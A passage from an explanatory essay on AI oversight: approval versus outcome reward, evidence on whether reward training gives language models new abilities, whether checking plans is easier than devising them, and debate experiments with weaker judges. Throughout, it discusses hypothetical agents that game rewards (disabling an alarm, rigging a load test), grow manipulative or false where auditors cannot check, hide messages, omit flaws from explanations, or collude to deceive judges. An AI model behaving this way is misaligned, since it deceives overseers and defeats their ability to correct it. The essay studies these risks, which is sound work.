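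Farquhar and colleagues would even allow thousands of hours of research into what a single action might do. Auditing this thoroughly may be affordable if it is rare. If an audit costs 100 times as much as the step it examines, and auditors examine only one step in 1,000, auditing adds 10% to the total cost. But those few ratings would have to be enough to train the agent.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay responded to the nanotechnology example by arguing that the agent did not start with the concept of a flux resonance. Either the concept is nonsense, and the supervisor should reject it, or the agent built it from other concepts that may be easier to understand. Designers could therefore reward explanations that a simulated supervisor understands well enough to rerun the experiments. This should work for a concept built in a few steps, as when someone explains a truss using hinged squares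 and triangles. It is less promising for the distrust of certain bolts, which comes from a pattern across thousands of reports and may have no short explanation.

Byrnes expects that an agent that earns approval by explaining itself will give clear explanations at first. Further training may make them more elaborate, then manipulative, and finally false wherever auditors can't check. He considers this much less bad than an agent manipulating people into helping it escape.

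Byrnes assumes that powerful AI will learn roughly as a human brain does within a lifetime, using a model of the world to imagine what a plan would lead to and a learned critic to estimate how good that would be. He warns that his conclusions might not apply to language models, and worries that there may be good counterarguments he didn't try hard enough to find. He also thought that the loss of capability might be zero or even negative for the systems of 2023, which weren't very good at working things out for themselves. The leading agents of 2026 still rely on language models, so his arguments are best read as a warning about what could happen if training comes to rely more on reward and less on human writing.

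### Christiano and Wei Dai on the cost of approval

Christiano also thinks approval has a serious drawback unless someone solves a further problem. He explained why in an online exchange with Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI alignment. Dai asked why a supervisor couldn't just give a low rating to any action they didn't understand, since this would hold the agent back only until better agents had made the supervisor more capable.

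Christiano replied that some actions work well even though the reasons are very hard to discover. Supervisors who forbid such an action may have to wait for a much more capable agent to help them understand it. By then there will be more sophisticated actions that are even harder to understand, so the supervisors may never catch up. A rival who trained an agent by rewarding results could use all of these actions immediately.

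Dai then asked why a supervisor couldn't see that an action had worked before and approve it for that reason. Christiano thought this kind of reasoning was too important to leave out, but he also thought it would bring back the dangers of rewarding results. His example was an agent that defends a computer network and gets a high reward when no attack appears to have happened. An agent that disabled the alarm would have the same record as one that stopped every attack. A supervisor who trusted that record would approve of disabling the alarm again, even if they always rated each action before seeing its result.

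Dai objected that people run the same risk when they make their own decisions. Someone might try several defences, happen on one that fools their detector, and use it more often. Christiano had said that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work, unless they get lucky or run a very powerful search. Dai pointed out that this isn't true of people who rely on what has worked before. This seems right, but training by reward may involve trying millions of variations, so it is far more likely than a person to find one that fools the detector.

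Christiano wanted *informed oversight*, in which the supervisor can work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. But the agent has learned from a lot of training data, and Christiano didn't know how to guarantee that a supervisor studying the same data would notice everything the agent had. He also doubted that asking the agent for an explanation would be enough, since rewarding an agent for convincing the supervisor doesn't obviously encourage it to be right.

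### Can people check a plan from something more capable?

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that any method of checking plans in advance could be good enough. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in some domain beforehand, the AI is "much weaker than humans in that domain". A powerful AI considers options that people don't, and its actions affect a world that people only partly understand. If its plan achieves something people couldn't, the AI must know something they don't, even if only that those actions lead to the desired result. Yudkowsky adds that you couldn't even be sure of understanding the plans of a human as smart as you who was trying to fool you.

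Yudkowsky's standard, that a supervisor must understand all of a plan's effects, is very high. Engineers approve bridges without knowing all their effects on traffic or house prices, and they can often tell that a design by a more skilled colleague is good if the colleague is honest. The standard makes more sense for an agent that may be trying to deceive its supervisor, because any effect the supervisor overlooked could be the one the agent wanted. How much his argument limits approval reward therefore depends on how likely training is to produce such an agent.

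Christiano called Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience, checking research is much easier than producing it in almost every field. For example, it is far easier to test whether someone has built a good computer chip than to build one. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees about fields where most of the expertise is knowing what to check. The chip is also a better example of measuring quality than of recognising it, because the easiest way to check a chip is to run it. Christiano thought that checking the design alone would almost certainly also be easier than producing it, but said he had less first-hand experience of this.

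The two men also disagree about what people would need to check. Yudkowsky has in mind a *pivotal act*, a single action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Christiano thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as safety research and convincing demonstrations of the risks. He expects early systems to carry out large projects by combining skills they practised on smaller tasks with quick feedback. If so, supervisors could test many of the pieces along the way instead of approving one enormous plan in advance.

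### Pride as approval without an expert judge

Byrnes thinks Christiano's proposals for building approval-directed agents are a dead end, but he wants to rescue the basic idea. In his 2026 essay, he suggests that people already do something similar when they act out of pride. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and might get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. The real Hugh would be impressed if the trick worked, but the Hugh whom Alex imagines is appalled as soon as Alex thinks of the plan, so the plan feels bad and Alex probably drops it.

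Byrnes attributes this to *Approval Reward*, a hypothesised part of the brain's inborn reward system that produces a pleasant feeling when people think of themselves in a way that someone they admire would approve of. The imagined judge doesn't have to understand the work. A string theorist might be proud of acting as Jesus or a cartoon character would want, although neither could assess a paper on string theory. In the truss example, an agent with something like this pride could search for designs that nobody else understood and still refuse to rig the load test. Its imagined judge could know nothing about trusses but would have to know what cheating is, and the agent would have to see rigging the test as cheating.

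Byrnes proposes this as a possibility and says he has no plan for building it. Dai doubted that people are a good precedent. He suggested that the smartest people may go into mathematics, where others can easily check their work, because philosophy and long-term strategy are much harder to judge. If so, people lose capability in the same way that Byrnes expects AI to. Dai couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the imagined approval of fictional or historical characters. Byrnes answered that he didn't need this to be anyone's main motive. He argued that if a few people sometimes do the right thing when they are sure that nobody will find out, or even that those they love will despise them for it, then brains can work this way and he can study how.

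Dai's other objection is harder to answer. He didn't see what would correct the approval an agent imagines if it drifted away from what is actually good. A real Hugh can tell Alex that he has misunderstood honesty, but a cartoon character can't. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) addresses a similar worry through an argument between an imaginary pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that people start to behave erratically or badly when they lack social contact or have unchecked power, so pride seems to need occasional real experiences of winning approval or getting caught. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble, and that if people do need such experiences, designers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it in an AI. The pessimist doubts this. If the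 pessimist is right, a real person would still have to catch the agent's misdeeds from time to time, including in work that person can't understand.

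## Do language models trained by reward learn anything their base models could not do?

If reward only strengthens what an agent already tries, a language model trained by reward should solve only problems that its base model could solve with enough attempts. Since 2025, researchers have tested this prediction mostly on mathematics and programming, where software can check each answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call this form of outcome reward *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR.

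Their usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a base model has a 0.001 probability of using a strategy in any one attempt, the strategy will appear at least once in about 63% of runs of 1,000 attempts. A base model may therefore already be able to produce a solution that doesn't appear when someone tries the model a few times.

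Researchers average pass@*k* over many problems and compare the base model with the trained one as *k* grows. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the first chance to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts, it falls from 99% to 50% because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem.

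### Problems the base model never solved

Some of the best evidence for new abilities comes from an artificial task for which the researchers knew all of the model's training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, invented rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as *ae* → *c* and *bc* → *a*. They trained a network from scratch on chains of single rewrites. Then they gave it long strings to reduce to one letter, and rewarded it only for a correctly formatted answer that ended in the right letter.

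The network could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of text) per attempt. On the harder problems, even the shortest solution made of single rewrites was too long to fit, so the network had to find a shortcut. For example, the rules turn *bae* into *bc* and then into *a*. Writing *bae* → *a* directly is valid and saves space, but the network's original training contained no combined steps like this.

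Before reward training, the network failed all 32 test problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Those nearly 33,000 failures put its average chance of success below about 1 in 11,000, with 95% confidence. After reward training, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, although it had never trained on problems that hard. It had learned combined steps on easier problems, which it sometimes solved, and then used them on the harder ones.

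Most early successes used single rewrites. Combined steps began to spread only around iteration 5,000 and became more common than single rewrites by about iteration 12,500. If training had stopped at iteration 4,000, the network would have appeared to improve at its old steps and little else.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried *rejection fine-tuning*, which discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. It worked less well. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. They attribute the difference to how each method treats failures. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and five failures. If each attempt is scored against the group's average, as in GRPO, each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The invalid rewrite gets 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5 in total,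 so training makes it less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the five failures and trains the model to imitate the whole successful attempt, including the invalid rewrite.

The main result also held for an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, in simplifying logic circuits. After training with GRPO, the model found valid short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. It could also apply its shortcuts to new variables, and it used one type of shortcut that no training problem had required.

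These results count against the prediction that training cannot produce anything the base model could not produce in a practical number of attempts. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that reward can strengthen only behaviour that appears in some attempt. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that the shortcuts emerged only if the original training had organised single rewrites into longer reductions that the network could later compress.

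### A few decisions in each answer

The changes look smaller on ordinary mathematics. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by GRPO. They tested both models on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. Training raised the single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write the answers again, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models differed on the next token. This happened at about 4% of tokens and raised the success rate to 18.4%, about nine tenths of the gain from training. Part of the benefit came from the first word. The trained model often began with "Alright, I have this problem", and making the base model start with "Alright" was enough to reach 13.2%. Later choices mattered more, since the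 success rate reached only 14.7% when the base model's own most likely token was inserted at the points of difference after that opening.

So the base model could carry out nearly every step of a solution, but it often took a wrong turn at a few critical points. Training did more than exaggerate the model's existing preferences. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling the base model's answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so that an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This gave no consistent improvement on the AIME, although the sampler left many more answers unfinished, which may have hidden some benefit. On an easier set of problems, it raised the success rate from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for reward training.

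Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, at 13 points during training on school mathematics. They planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training apparently didn't give the model a clearer internal representation of mistakes. But a model could learn a new way to solve problems without getting better at detecting errors, so this is only indirect evidence about new strategies.

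### The case that training narrows what a model can do

The best-known evidence that training by reward doesn't add new abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable settings) and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of mathematics problems, and other models on programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one set, Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

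In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, the model's success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt per problem but fell with 256 attempts. They also compared six training algorithms, and with each one, the trained model's success rate on one attempt remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's rate with 256. Reward training was therefore far from making the model reliable at everything the base model could do, let alone teaching it to do more.

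Wu and colleagues compared base and reward-trained models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts at some questions. They included ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers had argued in 2025 that prolonged training could enable a model to solve problems it previously could not. Its training included measures to keep it exploring, such as periodically resetting the reference version of the model that it was penalized for moving away from. Four of ProRL's developers also worked on the comparison, so the test was unlikely to be biased against the model.

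The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its base model had not, but failed 175 that the base model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Only nine of the 48 were in mathematics. On a graph-colouring puzzle, the first version raised the success rate on one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both it and the base model solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested, which better supports ProRL's claim.

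Losses like these are easy to explain if the base model solves a problem only occasionally. With a success rate of 1% and groups of eight attempts, 92% of groups contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Updates from other problems still change the network and may make the rare solution rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds the losses mainly in problems that the base model solves only some of the time.

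Two smaller experiments from late 2026 had results consistent with those of Yue and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that 200 training steps improved Qwen3-14B's score by 2.1 points with one attempt per problem, but that the base model scored higher with 64. The test had only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three points. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but they were easy enough that its average chance of success on a single attempt was already 23.5%.

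### Lucky answers and unchanged scores

Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability because it counts lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Given 1,000 attempts, it would "solve" a problem 63% of the time, the same as the rare strategy with *p* = 0.001. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time.

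Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind right answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23. On the AIME, leaving out an ambiguous case, the base model had sound solutions to five of six problems, and the trained model to four. A wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base models still caught up with the trained models in programming. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the main result, although the hand checks covered few hard problems.

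Mistakes by the checker matter more as the number of attempts grows. If it accepted one wrong answer in 10,000, a model that never solved a problem would still have a 56% chance of getting credit for it within 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare errors of this kind could affect their counts.

Pass@k can also miss a new strategy, because it counts how many problems the model solved, regardless of how it solved them. If a base model always designs a beam that passes a load test, and training teaches it to design a truss that also passes, pass@k is 100% before and after training.

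Yue and colleagues therefore also measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens of a text. The base model's perplexity was low on the trained model's answers to two AIME problems, and Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the base model could already have produced the same reasoning. But perplexity averages over every token. If an answer of 1,000 tokens depends on one token to which the base model gave a chance of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity of the whole answer by only about 1.4%. Since Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain came from 4% of tokens, low perplexity is weak evidence that the base model would have chosen the decisive tokens.

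### What the model knew and what the tasks required

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers taught their models different things beforehand and then rewarded them on tasks with different requirements. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, varied what they taught a model before rewarding it. They invented an arithmetic with scrambled symbols and used worked examples to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve problems of two to five steps. In some problems the model had to find the result from the starting number, and in others the starting number from the result.

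The researchers trained one group of models only on solutions that worked forwards through the steps, another only on solutions that worked backwards, and a third on both. They then rewarded correct answers to problems of six to nine steps.

| Solutions shown beforehand | Accuracy on 2–5 steps before reward training | Accuracy on 6–9 steps after it |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
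| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

Models that had seen both methods at first chose between them at random, then learned from reward which to use for each type of problem. Those that had seen only one method got better at it but never discovered the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed no new patterns of reasoning in any run. This is strong evidence that a model's starting repertoire matters, although they trained for at most 1,000 steps and penalised the models for moving away from their starting policy. With longer training or a weaker penalty, the models might have discovered more.

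Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by rewarding a model for combining skills. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 functions that transform a string, each with a meaningless name. One removed repeated letters, turning *aab* into *ab*, and another put marks around every letter. Once the model knew what each function did, they hid the definitions and rewarded it for correctly predicting the result of applying one function to the output of another. They then tested it on functions that hadn't appeared in the training by reward.

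Training by reward on pairs of functions raised accuracy on chains of three from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Training by reward on single functions left accuracy on these chains near zero. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three. The reward-trained model's lead also grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. On chains of five, it rose from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

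The model's mistakes also changed. Before this training, most of its failures on chains of three functions came from ignoring one of the functions or misunderstanding how they fitted together. Afterwards, when it failed, it usually understood the structure but misapplied a single function. The model had probably seen many nested functions in the code it was first trained on, so reward may have led it to use an existing skill in an unfamiliar setting. Before this training, though, that skill had helped it little on these problems.

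The new skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Training on pairs of string functions raised the model's accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, although it received no reward for playing Countdown. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also concludes that training by reward can teach a model to combine skills only if it already has each one.

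The training tasks must require the model to combine those skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reward on separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem required both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that called for a new approach. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same limit, but training on combined tasks helped with both the combinations and the separate skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding problems made of two linked questions to training raised accuracy on problems made of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

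Yuan and colleagues suspect that Yue and colleagues saw no new abilities because the problems in Yue's study gave models little incentive to learn any. A model that can already solve most problems in a few hundred attempts earns more reward by solving them more reliably than by inventing new methods. This explanation is consistent with the rewriting experiment, in which the old method couldn't fit into the space allowed. But it doesn't explain why ProRL, whose training included some puzzles that were hard for its base model, still lost more questions than it gained.

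Problems can also be too hard. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reward training lowered the success rate with 256 attempts by 0.5 points on average across five models. They then added three rounds in which they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability and trained it on a teacher's structured solutions before continuing with rewards. The same success rate rose to 9.8 points above the base models'. Because the teacher supplied successes that the models weren't finding for themselves, this is evidence for combining demonstrations with reward, not for reward alone.

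Longer training helps in some conditions and hurts in others. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the grading ignored formatting. But when Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of training on mathematics, the share of olympiad problems it solved within 256 attempts each fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. With more training, a model can discover more combinations if the tasks reward them, but otherwise it has longer to discard alternatives.

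A strategy learned on one type of problem may not work on another. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on the arithmetic game Countdown could handle more numbers than they had seen in training and build expressions with new shapes. But they learned balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes models that learned the intended strategy on their training problems but fell back on a brittle one when the problems became harder and less familiar.

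### Whether a very rare solution is already there

The dispute is partly about what should count as new. Yuan and colleagues point out that with unlimited attempts, pass@k would reach 100% for any reasonable model, because hardly any text has a probability of exactly zero. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero gave every legal move some chance before training, so it could in principle have played any of its later games by luck. Few people would say that the random network already contained the openings it later learned. If it didn't, a tiny probability in a base model isn't enough to show that the model already contained a strategy.

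One useful way to answer this is to ask how many drawings a supervisor would have to generate and test without the training. If a base model draws a truss once in 1,000 attempts, a supervisor with a quick load test can generate 3,000 drawings and have a 95% chance of finding one. Training would reduce the number of attempts needed for the next truss, but the base model and the load test could have produced the first one without it. If the base model draws a truss once in a million attempts, the supervisor would need about three million drawings for the same chance. Whether the design still counts as available to the supervisor depends on the time and money needed to draw and test that many, and for a real bridge it clearly wouldn't count.

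How training reaches a rare solution also matters. If a truss first appears by luck and training then makes trusses common, reward has only reinforced a lucky find. In the rewriting experiment, the network collected useful combinations of steps from easier problems and used them together on problems it had failed every time. It seems fair to call that devising a solution, even though every combination was made of familiar steps. Yuan and colleagues similarly define a new skill as a systematic combination of existing abilities that solves previously unsolvable problems. A truss would qualify, since a builder who had never thought of one could already cut bars and join them.

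Such combinations may still leave out ideas that require a different approach. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites work by Qin and colleagues in which reward training mostly made models better at carrying out solutions they could already plan. Weak planning kept the models from solving more unfamiliar problems, a limit described as a "coverage wall". Krishnamurthy and colleagues' forwards-only models had a similar limit. They learned to work through longer chains of arithmetic, but in up to 1,000 training steps they never learned to start from the answer and undo each operation.

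## Is it easier to recognise a good plan than to devise one?

Most of the experiments on language models used software to check the answers, whereas approval reward depends on a supervisor who can recognise good plans they couldn't have devised. People who expect this to work often argue that checking is generally easier than inventing, an intuition that comes partly from computer science.

### Quick to check, slow to find

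Suppose you have a list of 60 large numbers and want to pick some that add up exactly to a given total. If someone hands you a selection, you can check it with at most 59 additions. But there are 2⁶⁰ possible selections, or about 10¹⁸, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than 36 years to try them all.

This problem belongs to *NP*, a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

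A simple version of the truss problem has the same structure. With 20 fixed joints, there are 190 places to put a bar, and therefore 2¹⁹⁰ (about 10⁵⁷) possible designs. An engineer's program can calculate the weight of any one design and the force in each of its bars in well under a second.

Wentworth objected in 2022 that this shows less than people think. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP means only that, among these problems, checking is easier than solving. His counterexample was the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. Anyone can write one that prints the number 1 and stops. But no procedure can work out, for every possible program, whether it will halt. For example, someone might submit a program that searches for an exception to an unsettled mathematical conjecture and stops only if it finds one.

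Christiano replied that the intuition comes mostly from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. He compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but you can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, you can send back a program that might not halt and ask for one that obviously does. A supervisor who can't follow a drawing of a truss can ask for simpler bracing, although the clearer design may be heavier.

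Wentworth answered that borderline cases matter much more when the proposer is searching for whatever the checker will miss. Such a proposer will bring a pile that looks like 12 inches but isn't, rather than one that is visibly close to 6 inches. Wentworth thought that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review.

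Christiano pointed out that almost nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI needs only a meaningful chance of catching a bad result. This is a reasonable standard for training when mistakes are tolerable. Suppose an honest plan gets an average reward of 0.6, while a rigged plan gets 1 if the supervisor misses the trick and −1 if they catch it. Rigging then has a higher expected reward only if the supervisor catches it less than 20% of the time. But this threshold applies to the best-hidden trick the agent can find, which the supervisor may catch far less often than tricks in general. Catching most tricks is also not enough if a single miss could be catastrophic.

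They also disagreed about secure software. Wentworth said it is easier to write than to verify. Christiano agreed that this is true of arbitrary software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to look everywhere. But he said a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. A second AI could therefore search for flaws, and the supervisor would only have to judge what it found. He asked for an example of a flaw that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

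Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is very weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice the cases they get wrong. He suggested looking for examples in a contest for obscure C code, and cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people can't always tell when a lawyer has pointed out a real hole in an argument. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for C programs with concealed malicious behaviour, and thought that laypeople could understand the attacks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. He also suggested looking at fields where a claim can be tested afterwards. For example, if Alice says a program is vulnerable and nobody can follow her explanation, she can prove it by breaking in. Another participant objected that confirming one flaw after another never establishes that none are left.

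### Household goods and a contractor's code

Wentworth extended his argument to shopping in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He predicted that close research on nearly anything in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, would reveal a defect that made his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such defects. He described getting a sore neck at his desk and only later realising that his chair and screen forced him to hold it at a bad angle.

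He and Christiano had already argued about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These blow air out of the room, which draws warm air in from outside through gaps elsewhere in the building. The owner can feel the cold air from the machine without noticing how much of the cooling the warm air undoes.

Of Wentworth's examples, the one closest to training an agent is a customer who receives a large piece of C code from a contractor. The customer wants to know whether the code does what they want and has no security holes. Mathematical tools can in principle verify both, but stating exactly what the customer wants can take as much work as writing the code. A commenter added that someone writing code can stick to methods they understand, while someone checking it has to cope with whatever methods the writer chose.

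Christiano didn't reply to the post, but Shah, one of MONA's designers, objected that it attacked the wrong claim, because checking something can be hard and still be easier than inventing it. He said he didn't much care that his refrigerator might have hidden flaws unless creating a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another commenter gave the example of being able to tell that a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one.

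Wentworth agreed that whatever is easy to check is easy to outsource. His concern was that the easily checked properties rarely include everything that matters, and that for a dangerous AI system, one necessary property that nobody can check would be enough to cause disaster. Shah's comparison suits the decision whether to buy a bottle or make it yourself, but Wentworth's comparison matters more once training begins. An agent that earns approval for making light, strong bars has no incentive to prevent rust if the supervisor never thinks of it, and may even learn to make thinner bars that rust through sooner.

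### What the agent knows and the supervisor doesn't

A more intelligent supervisor wouldn't necessarily solve this. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains how an agent can know things about its own proposal that a smarter supervisor doesn't, because the agent had different thoughts while producing it. Reward encourages the agent's best work only if the agent can't improve on the supervisor's estimate of how good that work is. If the agent can predict when a rating will be too high or too low, it can earn more reward by exploiting the error than by doing better work.

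In one of Arbital's examples, a supervisor wants an agent to fill in part of a Sudoku grid with entries that belong to a complete solution. The agent solves the puzzle and submits a few squares from its solution, but the puzzle has many solutions and the supervisor's own attempts lead to different ones. If the supervisor thinks a fragment like this has a 10% chance of being valid and scores it 0.1, an agent that guesses plausible squares gets the same score, so training doesn't favour solving the puzzle over guessing.

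In the Sudoku example, the agent can show the whole grid. Arbital's next example has no such remedy. The supervisor wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages, but can't detect the messages and so has to give pictures with and without them the same score. Someone who knows how to extract a message can prove that a picture contains one, but no short demonstration can prove that a picture contains none. A plan for a company or a power station is more like the picture than the Sudoku, since its author can easily list its advantages but can't show that it has no serious drawback.

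The supervisor could reward the agent for informative explanations as well as good actions. According to Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the supervisor's rating of the action. The agent then has to choose between the two rewards, and may leave out a weakness in the action. Arbital notes that the agent may also choose actions because they offer a lot to explain. Reading the agent's reasoning directly would help, but only if the supervisor knew enough about how the agent works to interpret it.

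The agent may also be unable to put its knowledge into words. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well language models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could explain what was wrong with the bad ones. Their results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they couldn't or didn't express as criticism.

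### Judges with help

Christiano's proposal to let one AI find flaws in another's work is easier to test than the general dispute, because researchers can use questions with known answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic could help a weaker language model judge a stronger one. The stronger model answered a question and argued for its answer. In a *consultancy*, the judge heard only this argument. In a *debate*, a critic running on the same stronger model also examined the answer and argued that it was right or wrong. The judge then gave a verdict.

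The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule for changing one coloured grid into another. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges separately on right and wrong answers and averaged the two scores, which penalises a judge who approves everything. If 70% of answers are right, such a judge is correct 70% of the time but scores only 41 out of 100.

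| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Judge's success when solving alone | Points gained from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 15.7 |

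The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the two pairings with no clear gain, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked answers much less often after receiving a critique, tending to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The prompt's wording also affected the results: a simpler prompt cut the first Qwen gain to 7.3 points.

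Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, while rejecting about the same share of right ones. This is especially useful for reward, because accepting a wrong answer trains the agent to produce more like it. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further argument made no measurable difference. The puzzle results give some hope that judges can recognise solutions they couldn't devise, because those judges could solve few of the puzzles themselves. But nobody had trained the stronger models to win these judges' approval, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of such training, which is what worries Wentworth.

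Debate also did best of the four methods tested in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which measured how supervision fares as the gap in ability grows. The paper gave models Elo ratings, the system chess uses to compare players, in four games where one side tried to catch or resist deception by the other. It then estimated what would happen if each supervisor approved a slightly stronger system, which went on to supervise the next, much as Christiano had proposed. If the final system were 400 Elo points stronger than the first supervisor, the best chain of supervisors would succeed about 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in the other three games, which included finding a concealed flaw in code. Success fell further against stronger systems. The debate figure also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the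 judge.

Earlier experiments with human judges gave similarly mixed results. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they couldn't read. They were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after two models had argued for opposing answers and quoted from the story. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate over consultancy shrinks when judges can see the text. Some of the benefit therefore comes from finding evidence rather than judging it better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points to earlier consultancies in which many people made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

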